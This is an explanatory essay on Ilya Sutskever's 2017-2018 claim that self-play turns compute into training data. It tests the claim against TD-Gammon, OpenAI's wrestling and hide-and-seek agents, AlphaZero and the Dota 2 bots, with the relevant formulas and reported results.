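# Ilya Sutskever's argument that self-play turns compute into data

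## What Sutskever claimed for self-play in 2017 and 2018

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who worked on the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012 and co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015. In 2017 and 2018, as OpenAI's research director, he argued that self-play was a promising route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Self-play means training an agent in a game against current or earlier copies of itself. The copies are about as strong as the agent, so it always has a useful opponent, and their games supply training examples that nobody had to collect. Sutskever summarized this by saying that self-play turns compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, into data.

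### Learning by trial and error

Self-play is usually a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and occasionally receives a reward, a number that measures success. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the systems that interested Sutskever, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters.

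Sutskever, in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture at MIT, boiled the method down to a few steps. The agent adds some randomness to its actions and compares the result with what it expected. If the result was better, it changes its parameters so that it will take those actions more often. In the version known as policy gradient, the change in the parameters after an action a in a situation s is proportional to

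(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, R is the reward that followed, and b is the reward the agent expected. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if R is larger than b and in the opposite direction if R is smaller. If the two are equal, the agent learns nothing from the attempt.

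In self-play, no person has to say what the right action was, unlike in supervised learning, where somebody supplies the desired answer for every example. This difference explains why data made by people looked like the scarce input. Sutskever (2018), in *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*, said that data is "really hard to get" while computing is easier to get. He also told the MIT audience that processors for neural networks would become much faster over the next few years, which would make computing even easier to get.

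Sutskever conceded, however, that the reinforcement learning algorithms of the day used data inefficiently, so an agent needed a great many attempts. It therefore needed a simulator, a program that plays out a game or a physical world so that the agent can practise in it. A beginner may also never reach a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, known as shaped rewards. Self-play helps with this problem too, because one of two unskilled players can still win.

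### TD-Gammon

Sutskever traced self-play back to the 1960s, and the precedent he leaned on most was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, described a small network that takes in a board position and puts out an estimate, P, of White's chance of winning. To choose a move, the program scores every position it can legally reach and takes the one that is best for the side to move. The same network plays both sides. After each move it adjusts its weights w so that its earlier estimates come closer to its newest one:

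w(t+1) − w(t) = α [P(t+1) − P(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P(k), summed over k = 1 to t

The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ sets how far back in the game a correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so real wins and losses gradually shape the estimates for earlier positions, all the way back to the opening.

Tesauro did not expect much from self-play. Random players took hundreds or thousands of moves to finish a game that competent players finish in 50 or 60, and his untrained networks won about 1% of games against Gammontool, a commercial-grade program. After 200,000 games of self-play, a network with 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) won 66.2%. His best network trained on human experts' choices in more than 15,000 positions won 59.4%. The self-taught network also beat it head to head, 55% to 45% over 10,000 games.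 Larger networks did better but needed more games, and computing time grew with the square of the number of weights, from several hours for the smallest network to two weeks for the one with 40 hidden units. This fits Sutskever's argument, because extra computing time produced more games, and those games were better training data than the human examples.

His retelling was imprecise, however. At MIT he said that TD-Gammon used Q-learning, had between 10 and 80 hidden units, and beat the world champion. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in a situation, while Tesauro's method, TD(λ), estimated the value of positions. That difference hardly matters for the argument. The network sizes matter more, because the largest network relied partly on human knowledge. The networks that saw only the raw board had at most 40 hidden units. The one with 80, the strongest player in that first paper,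 also received hand-crafted features that encoded expert concepts, taken from Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon.

Tesauro's papers do not report a victory over a world champion. Bill Robertie, who had twice held the title, won 18 of 31 games against the 80-unit network. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that later versions lost to leading players by a net 13 points over 51 games, then 7 points over 38 games, then 1 point over 40 games against Robertie. The backgammon program that did beat a reigning champion was Hans Berliner's BKG, which won a short match in 1979 and was not developed through self-play. Sutskever's exaggeration is still mild, because according to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon with a shallow search of the moves ahead surpassed even the best human players.

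His claim that TD-Gammon had found strategies experts had missed was right, and Tesauro documents a good example. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of quickly building a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. A few top players tried splitting and won tournaments, and slotting then almost disappeared from competition.

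Tesauro was more careful than Sutskever about what the success implied for other games. Dice force players into varied positions and help even randomly played games end. He warned that in a game without chance, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a horrible strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

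### Creatures that compete for a cube

The other precedent was Karl Sims's 1994 work. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the Sims video that Sutskever recommended, shows simulated animals made of blocks, some of which fight for control of a green cube. Sims bred the creatures rather than training them with reinforcement learning. He used populations of typically 300, let the best fifth survive each generation, and varied both their bodies and the circuits that moved them. A creature's score depended on how much closer to the cube it finished than its opponent.

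Some of Sims's creatures learned to cover the cube, others learned to bat it aside and catch it with a second arm, and rivals developed counters to each other's strategies. Sutskever concluded from this that agents create the challenge for one another. In some of Sims's runs the lead changed hands many times, but in others one species found a good strategy early and its rival never countered it. Sims usually bred two separate species against each other, which is not quite self-play, because one species can become stronger than the other, whereas an agent playing a copy of itself always faces an equal opponent.

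### From a private email to public talks

Sutskever made his earliest claims for self-play in a private progress report, which he sent on 12 June 2017 to Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, then its co-chair. OpenAI (2024) published the report during a legal dispute with Musk. Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI", Sutskever called self-play "magical", because agents in a shared environment meet "the exact level of challenge" however intelligent they are. He wrote that children find each other's company challenging, and that a group of superintelligences of similar ability would too. He concluded that the "solution" to self-play is to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". He also argued that self-play gives "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

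The same email discussed compute at length, but separately from self-play. Sutskever reported that OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 improved when it had more processors, and he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He did not yet claim that self-play converts compute into data. He was also vague about how skill in a game would become general ability. He mentioned ant-shaped robots that had learned to struggle with each other, and agents that were starting to develop a language, which he described as work in progress.

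On 7 December 2017 Sutskever gave a twenty-minute talk at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference. The programme of NeurIPS's *Metalearning Symposium* (2017) lists it as "Self-Play". The MIT lecture followed early in 2018. A January course schedule, preserved in Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程* (2018), lists it for 1 February, and the video appeared on 25 April. Before the video appeared, he also spoke at the ScaledML conference, whose organisers posted an edited transcript on 19 April.

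At MIT, Sutskever said explicitly that self-play turns compute into data. He also offered a theory of why the approach might lead beyond games. He suggested that the human brain grew quickly over the past two million years because survival came to depend less on predators than on standing in the tribe, and a slightly larger brain is an advantage among large-brained rivals. He was modest about the evidence for this, citing "at least one paper" on social apes and social birds. If the approach succeeded, he said, it should produce a society of agents with language, negotiation, trade and politics, and he speculated that their competence could then rise very fast.

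### Four claims, held with unequal confidence

The argument contains four claims, and they do not stand or fall together:

1. Difficulty: an equal opponent always sets a task of the right difficulty.
2. Data: compute spent on self-play becomes training data.
3. Limits: a simple environment can produce behaviour of unbounded complexity.
4. Transfer: agents can carry the skills they learn in self-play over to useful tasks.

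Sutskever was most confident in his claim that self-play gives an agent tasks of suitable difficulty. At ScaledML he said that an agent in self-play wins half its games however good or bad it is, and so has a natural curriculum, meaning the order and difficulty of the tasks a learner meets during training. He called this curriculum perfectly fine-grained in the abstract of his Toronto talk, *Meta Learning and Self Play*. At MIT he explained that an agent must sometimes win and sometimes lose in order to learn. He qualified this only slightly, saying that the opponent is "roughly" as good as the agent and that the competition stays level in a "well-balanced" environment.

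He stated the claim about data just as flatly. His example was the Dota bot, which went from random play to beating the world champion at the one-against-one version of the game in about five months. But in the MIT lecture he spoke of turning compute into "data or generalization", which are different things. A million games of backgammon are data about backgammon, but they may not teach an agent anything about another task.

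Sutskever softened his wording about the limits of self-play after the June 2017 email. "Without bound" became "potentially without bound" at MIT and a "potentially indefinite incentive for improvement" in the Toronto abstract. At ScaledML he said there was basically no bound "if you set it up just right". That condition matters because an equal opponent gives an agent a reason to improve, but the game has to leave it room to do so. Two equal players of noughts and crosses soon reach perfect play, and after that every game is a draw. Sutskever didn't explain how to avoid this, beyond hinting in his MIT answers that the game should be sufficiently open-ended.

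Sutskever had the least evidence for transfer, the use of skills learned in self-play on other tasks, and he said so. His evidence came from two simulated humanoids that OpenAI had trained to push each other out of a ring. Researchers then removed one of them and applied large random forces to the other, which kept its balance reasonably well. This transfer is modest because, as Sutskever pointed out, the wrestler had spent its training being pushed. He had hoped to fine-tune such agents on a useful task that was otherwise out of reach, but at ScaledML he reported that this "hasn't been done". At MIT he said the biggest open question in the research was how to train agents in self-play so that they can afterwards solve a set of tasks that people specify. He added that it is hard to control which skills the agents learn. In another email of July 2017, which OpenAI also published, he had listed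 using knowledge about one thing to learn another among the key ideas still missing for AGI.

A listener at MIT asked whether agents would need an accurate simulation of the physical world before they could work in the real one. Sutskever was very certain that they would not. He compared self-play to school, where an agent would learn to solve problems, negotiate and persist. It would then go out into a world where many of its assumptions were false and have to start over to some extent, so he wanted systems that never stop training. His answer is sensible, but it is a hope about future algorithms, and the whole route to AGI depends on it. If skills learned in self-play don't transfer to the real world, self-play could produce only superb game players, even if the other three claims are true.

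Another questioner called the state of language models, programs that learn to predict text, "pretty abysmal", and asked for the most productive way forward. Sutskever agreed that language was still far from great and that something fundamental was missing. But he expected that simply training bigger and deeper versions of existing models would go "surprisingly far". He thought a model with a thousand layers would be pretty amazing, and that only a lack of compute stood in the way. Such a model needs a large supply of text, nearly all of which people had written, rather than an opponent or a simulator. Sutskever had spent a long stretch of the lecture on self-play, but he gave this forecast in reply to a question.

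## How an equal opponent sets the difficulty, and where this fails

Arithmetic supports Sutskever's claim that an equal opponent is the best one to learn from. Suppose an agent wins a game with probability p and otherwise loses, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance of the result, a measure of how much it differs from one game to the next, is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 against an equal opponent, where p is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 against an opponent the agent beats 99 times out of 100. The result of an even game also carries the most information, 1 bit, like a coin toss. The result of the lopsided game carries about 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always wins.

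The variance matters because policy gradient multiplies each change in the parameters by R − b, the reward minus the expected reward. An agent that wins with probability p has an expected reward of p, so R − b is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss. The average of its square is the variance, p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the agent wins about 99 games in 100, and each win barely changes it because R − b is only 0.01.

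Progress is also easiest to detect in an even match. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show this with the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. Elo predicts that an agent with rating f(v) beats one with rating f(w) with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a constant. The slope of this curve is αp(1 − p), so a small gain in rating raises the chance of winning about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Against a much weaker opponent, the learning signal practically vanishes. Self-play avoids this by raising the opponent's level along with the agent's.

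Even odds are not enough for learning, though. Two agents that bet on coin tosses are always evenly matched, but they have nothing to learn because nothing they do affects the result. The 1 bit from a win or loss is also very little information for a game of several hundred moves, because it doesn't identify which moves won the game.

### When beating the latest version leads nowhere

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can fail even though every match is fair. An agent that starts out always playing rock, and is trained to beat its latest version, learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it every time, so the training record looks like steady progress, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

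Self-play in this simple form relies on transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Where this holds, an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Balduzzi and colleagues studied a broad class of two-player games, in which the players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. They proved that every such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents cancel out its losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, so the reliability of simple self-play depends on how large the cyclic part is.

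Cycles are common in games where players move simultaneously or cannot see everything, such as poker and StarCraft. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see the whole position. (In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone.) In other games, self-play may cycle between strategies and produce agents that are easy to exploit. TD-Gammon may therefore make self-play look more reliable than it is in games like Dota 2, because backgammon players see the whole board, while Dota 2 players see only part of the map.

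Sutskever had already seen this problem in OpenAI's Dota bot. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017 that the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America, but that it "can also be exploited by playing weirdly". An agent trained only against copies of itself gets no practice against strategies the copies never try. Eight days later, he reported that unconventional strategies no longer beat the bot.

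### Playing against the past

The usual remedy is to have the agent play against a mix of its past versions, as OpenAI later did with its Dota 2 team, OpenAI Five. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a procedure for solving games that George Brown proposed in an unpublished RAND Corporation report in 1949 and published in 1951. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far, rather than to the latest move.

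In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock still switches to paper, but it stays with paper until the record contains enough paper to make scissors the better reply. It then stays with scissors for even longer. The runs keep getting longer, but more slowly than the record as a whole, so the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the record each approach one third. That is the only mix that no opponent can beat on average.

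Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. As play goes on, the mix of strategies in a player's record comes to guarantee as much as any strategy could. Her theorem applies to the whole record, not to the latest choice. In the example, the player repeats rock, paper or scissors for long stretches, and an opponent who notices can beat it. Developers who keep only the final agent may therefore lose the robustness that the full record provides. Neural networks also find only approximate best replies.

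The theorem doesn't extend to games in which both players can gain. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, recounts that researchers hoped the procedure would always converge to an equilibrium until Lloyd Shapley found a game with three strategies per player in which it does not. This is a difficulty for the most ambitious part of Sutskever's argument, because the society of agents he imagined would negotiate and trade, and trade is not zero-sum.

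Balduzzi and colleagues also trained agents against populations of other agents in a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources between several contests. Any division loses to some other division, so the game is highly cyclic. Agents trained against a weighted mix of the population did far better than agents trained by plain self-play. The best method also rewarded agents for specialising in the opponents they could already beat.

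### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

Sutskever helped to test these ideas himself. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, a paper he co-wrote, trained four-legged "ants" and humanoids in a simulated physical world. They set up four contests:

- **Run to Goal:** two agents start face to face, and each tries to be the first to reach a goal behind the other.
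- **You Shall Not Pass:** one agent tries to get across while the other blocks it and tries to stay upright.
- **Sumo:** each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring.
- **Kick and Defend:** one agent takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.

A win was usually worth +1000 and a loss −1000. The paper repeats the claim that self-play provides a "perfect curriculum", but in its experiments the researchers had to do a lot to arrange one.

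Their first difficulty was that beginners could not win. In Run to Goal both agents received −1000 if neither reached its goal, and in Sumo both received −1000 for a draw. Two humanoids that cannot walk therefore don't win half their games each. They both lose every time, and the variance is zero. The researchers solved this with a hand-made "exploration reward" for basic movement. In Sumo, for example, it paid agents for standing and for staying near the centre of the ring, and charged them for effort and hard impacts. At step t of a game that ends at step T, the total reward was

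r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) I[t = T] R

Here s_t is the exploration reward and R is the reward for the contest's result. I[t = T] equals 1 at the final step and 0 at every other step. The weight α_t fell steadily to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, after which only the result counted.

The researchers called the exploration reward crucial, but keeping it throughout training hurt the agents' performance. Sumo wrestlers that kept it learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and a kicker learned to carry the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose exploration reward had faded out clearly beat them, and also developed skills that nobody had rewarded directly. Humanoids learned to duck under a blocker's arms, and a kicker learned to feint left and right before shooting. This is good evidence that agents can learn further skills from competition once people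 have taught them the basics.

The choice of opponent also caused trouble. When two ants in Run to Goal trained only against each other's latest version, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. Each ant had its own network, so it was training against a rival rather than an exact copy of itself. Training was more stable against randomly chosen older versions of the opponent. In Sumo, the researchers then trained each agent against its own past versions, using a different range of versions for each, and had the resulting agents fight one another. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. Draws count as neither wins nor losses.

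| Versions used as opponents in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent 50% | 63% | 36% |
| All | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest version, the most evenly matched opponent available, gave the worst result for both the ant and the humanoid. Older versions are usually weaker, so an agent that trains against them should win more than half its games and learn less from each result, but their variety evidently made up for this. Opponents could be too weak to be useful, however. The humanoid did best without its oldest versions, which would make sense if, as Bansal and colleagues suggest, an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps while an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring. Sutskever's 50% rule is therefore a good first approximation, but a designer also has to weigh evenly matched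 opponents against varied ones.

Even this mix did not fully prevent agents from specialising in one opponent. After very long training, they did well against familiar rivals but badly against agents from a separate training run. Training three policies together, each against the others' current and past versions, produced clearly stronger humanoids but made little difference to ants. The researchers also had to control the difficulty of the setting by gradually widening the range of starting positions for the ball and the players. Kickers could not learn when these positions varied widely from the outset, and if the positions never changed, they learned to kick from only one spot.

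The researchers also tested the lone wrestler that Sutskever described in his talks. They filled the inputs for its missing opponent with zeros and pushed it every 50 steps with a force that then died away. At the weakest force, it lasted 372 steps on average, out of a maximum of 500, while a humanoid trained alone to walk lasted 179. At three times that force, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler lasted longer at every strength, but the comparison favoured it because the walker had never practised holding its ground. A humanoid trained alone to stand still while being pushed would have been a harder test.

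### Hide-and-seek

Two years later, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) became OpenAI's best-known demonstration of a self-made curriculum. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game.

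The agents went through six phases. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last phase. But after 380 million games in total, seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surfing" on the box to the shelter, which a quirk of the simulator allowed. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

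This supports Sutskever more strongly than the wrestling does, because each solution created a new problem for the other side. But a standard run needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, to reach the fourth phase, although this took only 34 hours with large-scale computing. Runs that used much smaller batches of experience for each update never reached that phase. The curriculum also depended on variety that people had built into the simulated world. The agents went through all six phases when the rooms, boxes and starting positions were random, but only two when the researchers removed the walls and kept everything else constant.

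Baker and colleagues then tested whether the hide-and-seek agents' skills transferred to five new tasks in the same simulated world. They retrained the agents on each task and compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall on each side. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it.

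The shelter result is the most damaging, since building shelters was exactly what these agents had learned to do. The researchers also retrained agents from each of the six phases on the same tasks. On the lock-and-return task, agents from the last phase did 20% better than agents from the first, so memory or navigation had improved. But on the two building tasks, agents from the first phase, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the later ones. Baker and colleagues think that the agents' skills were entangled with the details of hide-and-seek, and that mainly general ways of representing the world carried over. Within hide-and-seek, the agents coped fairly well with somewhat more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had trained with. These tests gave little support to Sutskever's hope of fine-tuning self-play agents for useful work.

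### Whether there is a bound

How far self-play can go also depends on the game. The hide-and-seek agents ran out of new strategies to discover. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the strategies available in their world were "inherently bounded" and that the agents would probably not go beyond the six phases. Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, because once both players play perfectly, every game is a draw and the result carries no information, even though the opponents are exactly equal. In Go, perfect play is so far off that this limit hardly matters in practice, but self-play rewards even a superb Go player only for getting better at Go.

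*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) defines open-endedness for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on facts it does not know at the start. For each level of reward, the paper considers how much information about these facts an agent needs to reach it. It calls an environment open-ended if this amount, averaged over the agent's rewards so far, can keep growing in proportion to time. This means the agent must always be able to earn more reward by learning more.

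An environment with finitely many actions cannot be open-ended. Picking one of N actions takes at most log N units of information, so useful knowledge has a ceiling however long the agent practises. Having infinitely many actions is not enough by itself. If their average rewards are independent, learning about one action doesn't help with the others, and useful information grows at most with the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy constructed an open-ended environment with an endless list of items, most of them harmful and some valuable, from which the agent may choose any finite number at once. The agent can always improve by finding another valuable item and adding it to its selection. The rewards need not grow without limit, because a version in which every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended.

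These results concern a single agent in an unknown world. In Go, the rules are fully known and a player only has to work out their consequences, so the results do not refute Sutskever directly. But the argument about finite choices also applies to self-play. A game with finitely many positions and moves has finitely many strategies, and a network of fixed size has finitely many settings, so "no bound" can be literally true only if both the game and the agent can grow.

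Some recent researchers have therefore tried to keep adding new challenges. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that learning in a fixed environment stagnates when no new challenges arise, even if several agents train together, and that a system should keep generating new tasks that are still learnable. *SPADE* (2026) applies the idea to language models. One part of the system writes complete new environments as computer programs, and another part, trained alongside it, has to solve them. This could let learning continue beyond the limit of any single game, but it gives up the simplest attraction of self-play, which is that a copy is automatically an equal opponent. A newly written environment may be trivial or impossible, so the designers need another way to set the difficulty.

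## How self-play produces training data: AlphaZero and Dota 2

A copy of an agent is an equal opponent, but it adds no new knowledge, so self-play needs another source of better moves to turn compute into useful data. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found a particularly clear solution for board games with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. OpenAI's Dota 2 bots relied on simpler trial and error, and OpenAI measured how much the extra computation improved their skill.

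### How AlphaZero labels its own games

The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero skipped this step, as Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). It started from random play, and after three days of playing itself it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it also outperformed AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

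Two months later DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

During training, the program runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the search averages these evaluations for each move. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.

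The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, because it looks at what happens next. A move may seem strong until the search finds the reply that refutes it. Averaging helps too, since errors in single evaluations tend to cancel out. When the game ends, the rules determine its result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖², summed over the moves a

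The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages large parameters.

Suppose the network gives three moves in a chess position probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and forecasts a slight advantage, v = 0.1. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, so only 160 of the 800 simulations go through that move, while 560 go through the second and 80 through the third. This makes π 20%, 70% and 10%. The program picks its move at random with these probabilities and wins the game, so z = 1.

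The position now has two labels that no person supplied. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so training raises v. The second term is 1.14 and would fall to 0.80 if p matched π, so training shifts probability from the first move to the second. When a similar position comes up, the network will favour the second move from the start, and the search can use more of its simulations to explore what follows.

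The network learns from more than its own predictions, because the search applies the exact rules of the game as it looks ahead, and the rules also determine the final result. The program also needs to try a variety of moves, which Tesauro had warned could be a problem in games without dice. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore.

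### What the games cost

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours, and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to generate the games and only 64 second-generation TPUs to train on them, so most of the chips were used to turn compute into data.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 games. In the final evaluation of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). The version in that evaluation trained on Go for 13 days, compared with 34 hours for the earlier one. VentureBeat reported that DeepMind again used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, with 16 second-generation ones.

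AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 0.4 seconds of thinking time per move, according to *AlphaZero Results* (McAllester, 2020). An independent analysis titled *AlphaGo Zero* assumes 250 moves per game and estimates that the games took about 500 million seconds, or 16 years, of computing. Fitting that into three days takes roughly 2,000 TPUs. The analysis reports that Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team confirmed this figure.

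People contributed little knowledge of the games beyond the rules. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board, scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves, and cut off very long games. But the rules also provided a perfect and very fast simulator, which few real tasks have. DeepMind used the same general learning method for each game but trained a separate network for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

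### The one-against-one Dota bot

Dota 2 is a harder test of the argument, because a game involves thousands of small decisions and players see only part of the map. In the full game, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, but OpenAI started with a one-on-one version. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) states that the bot learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating people or searching ahead. Its training data therefore came only from trial and error, without the improved moves that AlphaZero's search provides.

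OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives dates for the bot's progress, measured by the game's own player ratings. Of the game's players, 15% were rated below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 March | In a simplified setting, the agent learns to attack a scripted enemy while keeping its distance |
| 8 May | A tester rated 1,500 says he is improving faster than the bot |
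| Early June | The bot beats this tester |
| 30 June | It wins most games against a tester rated 3,000 |
| 8 July | It barely wins its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500 |
| 7 August | It beats two professionals and a former professional, losing one game in nine |
| 9 August | It beats Arteezy, a top player, 10–0 |
| 10 August | It beats Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0 |
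| 11 August | It beats Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 |

This five-month rise, which Sutskever cited, doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI kept changing the system. OpenAI attributed the improvement to new features and better algorithms as well as larger scale, and described its method in the final week as self-play with small amounts of "coaching".

The bot's play depended partly on the coaching. It could buy only from a list of a few dozen permitted item combinations. When the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, OpenAI added that purchase to the list so that the bot would meet it in training. Two days later, a new version was losing a lot of health in the opening, apparently to bait its opponent into attacking. Engineers used an older version for the opening until further self-play fixed the problem. They also trained the bot separately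 to block its own creeps, a manoeuvre that takes place before the opponent appears.

OpenAI also had to add variety to the experience that self-play produced. In June 2018, it reported that its first agent had beaten scripted bots in March 2017 but became confused against people. The agent began to beat people after researchers randomised the heroes' health, speed and other properties during training. When a tester later kept beating the bot, they increased the randomisation and the tester started to lose.

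More computation could replace some of this help. OpenAI trained one version with a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while, but still reached semi-professional level. A team member also left a two-against-two version training while he was on holiday, and it learned to block creeps without any special reward. For these skills at least, human guidance therefore seems to have reduced the computation needed without being essential.

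### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), which Sutskever co-wrote, describes OpenAI Five, the system OpenAI trained to play the full game. Each of its five heroes was controlled by a separate copy of a network with about 159 million parameters. The system chose an action about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. It played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the other 20%, to guard against the cycles that simple self-play can get stuck in.

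Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019. By the time OpenAI Five met the reigning world champions, OG, it had used about 770 PFLOPS/s-days of compute, where one PFLOPS/s-day is a day of calculation at 10^15 operations per second. It won the match 2–0 on 13 April 2019. People had shaped the system in several ways:

- Team members used their knowledge of the game to design a shaped reward for things like collecting resources and staying alive. Berner and colleagues considered these extra signals important for success.
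- Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers items.
- The system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and excluded items that let a player control several units at once.
- Researchers randomised parts of the game, including the heroes and their purchases, so that training covered more situations.
- The network received organised data about the game rather than the picture on the screen, and saw all the available information at once, whereas a person has to click to see some of it.

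These choices narrow the achievement, but OpenAI Five still learned its fighting and overall strategy without scripts or recorded human games.

### The rate of exchange

Berner and colleagues measured how efficiently their system turned computation into skill. They made each batch, the experience used for one network update, eight times as large and used proportionally more machines to produce and process it. Early in training, the system reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast. Each update used about eight times as much computation, so the total needed to reach that level roughly tripled. The speed-up seemed to grow with skill, and they suspected that the trade-off between computation and time might be better later in training.

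The data also went out of date quickly. In early versions of the system, experience could be several hours old by the time the network learned from it, and it was often useless or harmful because the policy had changed. Even a delay of about eight versions of the policy, or a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of experience two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. This limits the comparison with data that people collect, because a collection of human text lasts for years and can train many models, while OpenAI Five needed a constant supply of new games. The tests of delay and reuse were small, though, and covered only about the first week of training.

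Human decisions had an even larger effect on how much compute was needed to reach a given level of play. OpenAI altered the system more than twenty times during the ten-month run, then trained a new agent, Rerun, using only the final design. Rerun needed about 150 PFLOPS/s-days, a fifth of the original amount, and won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. This reduction depended on what OpenAI had learned during the first run.

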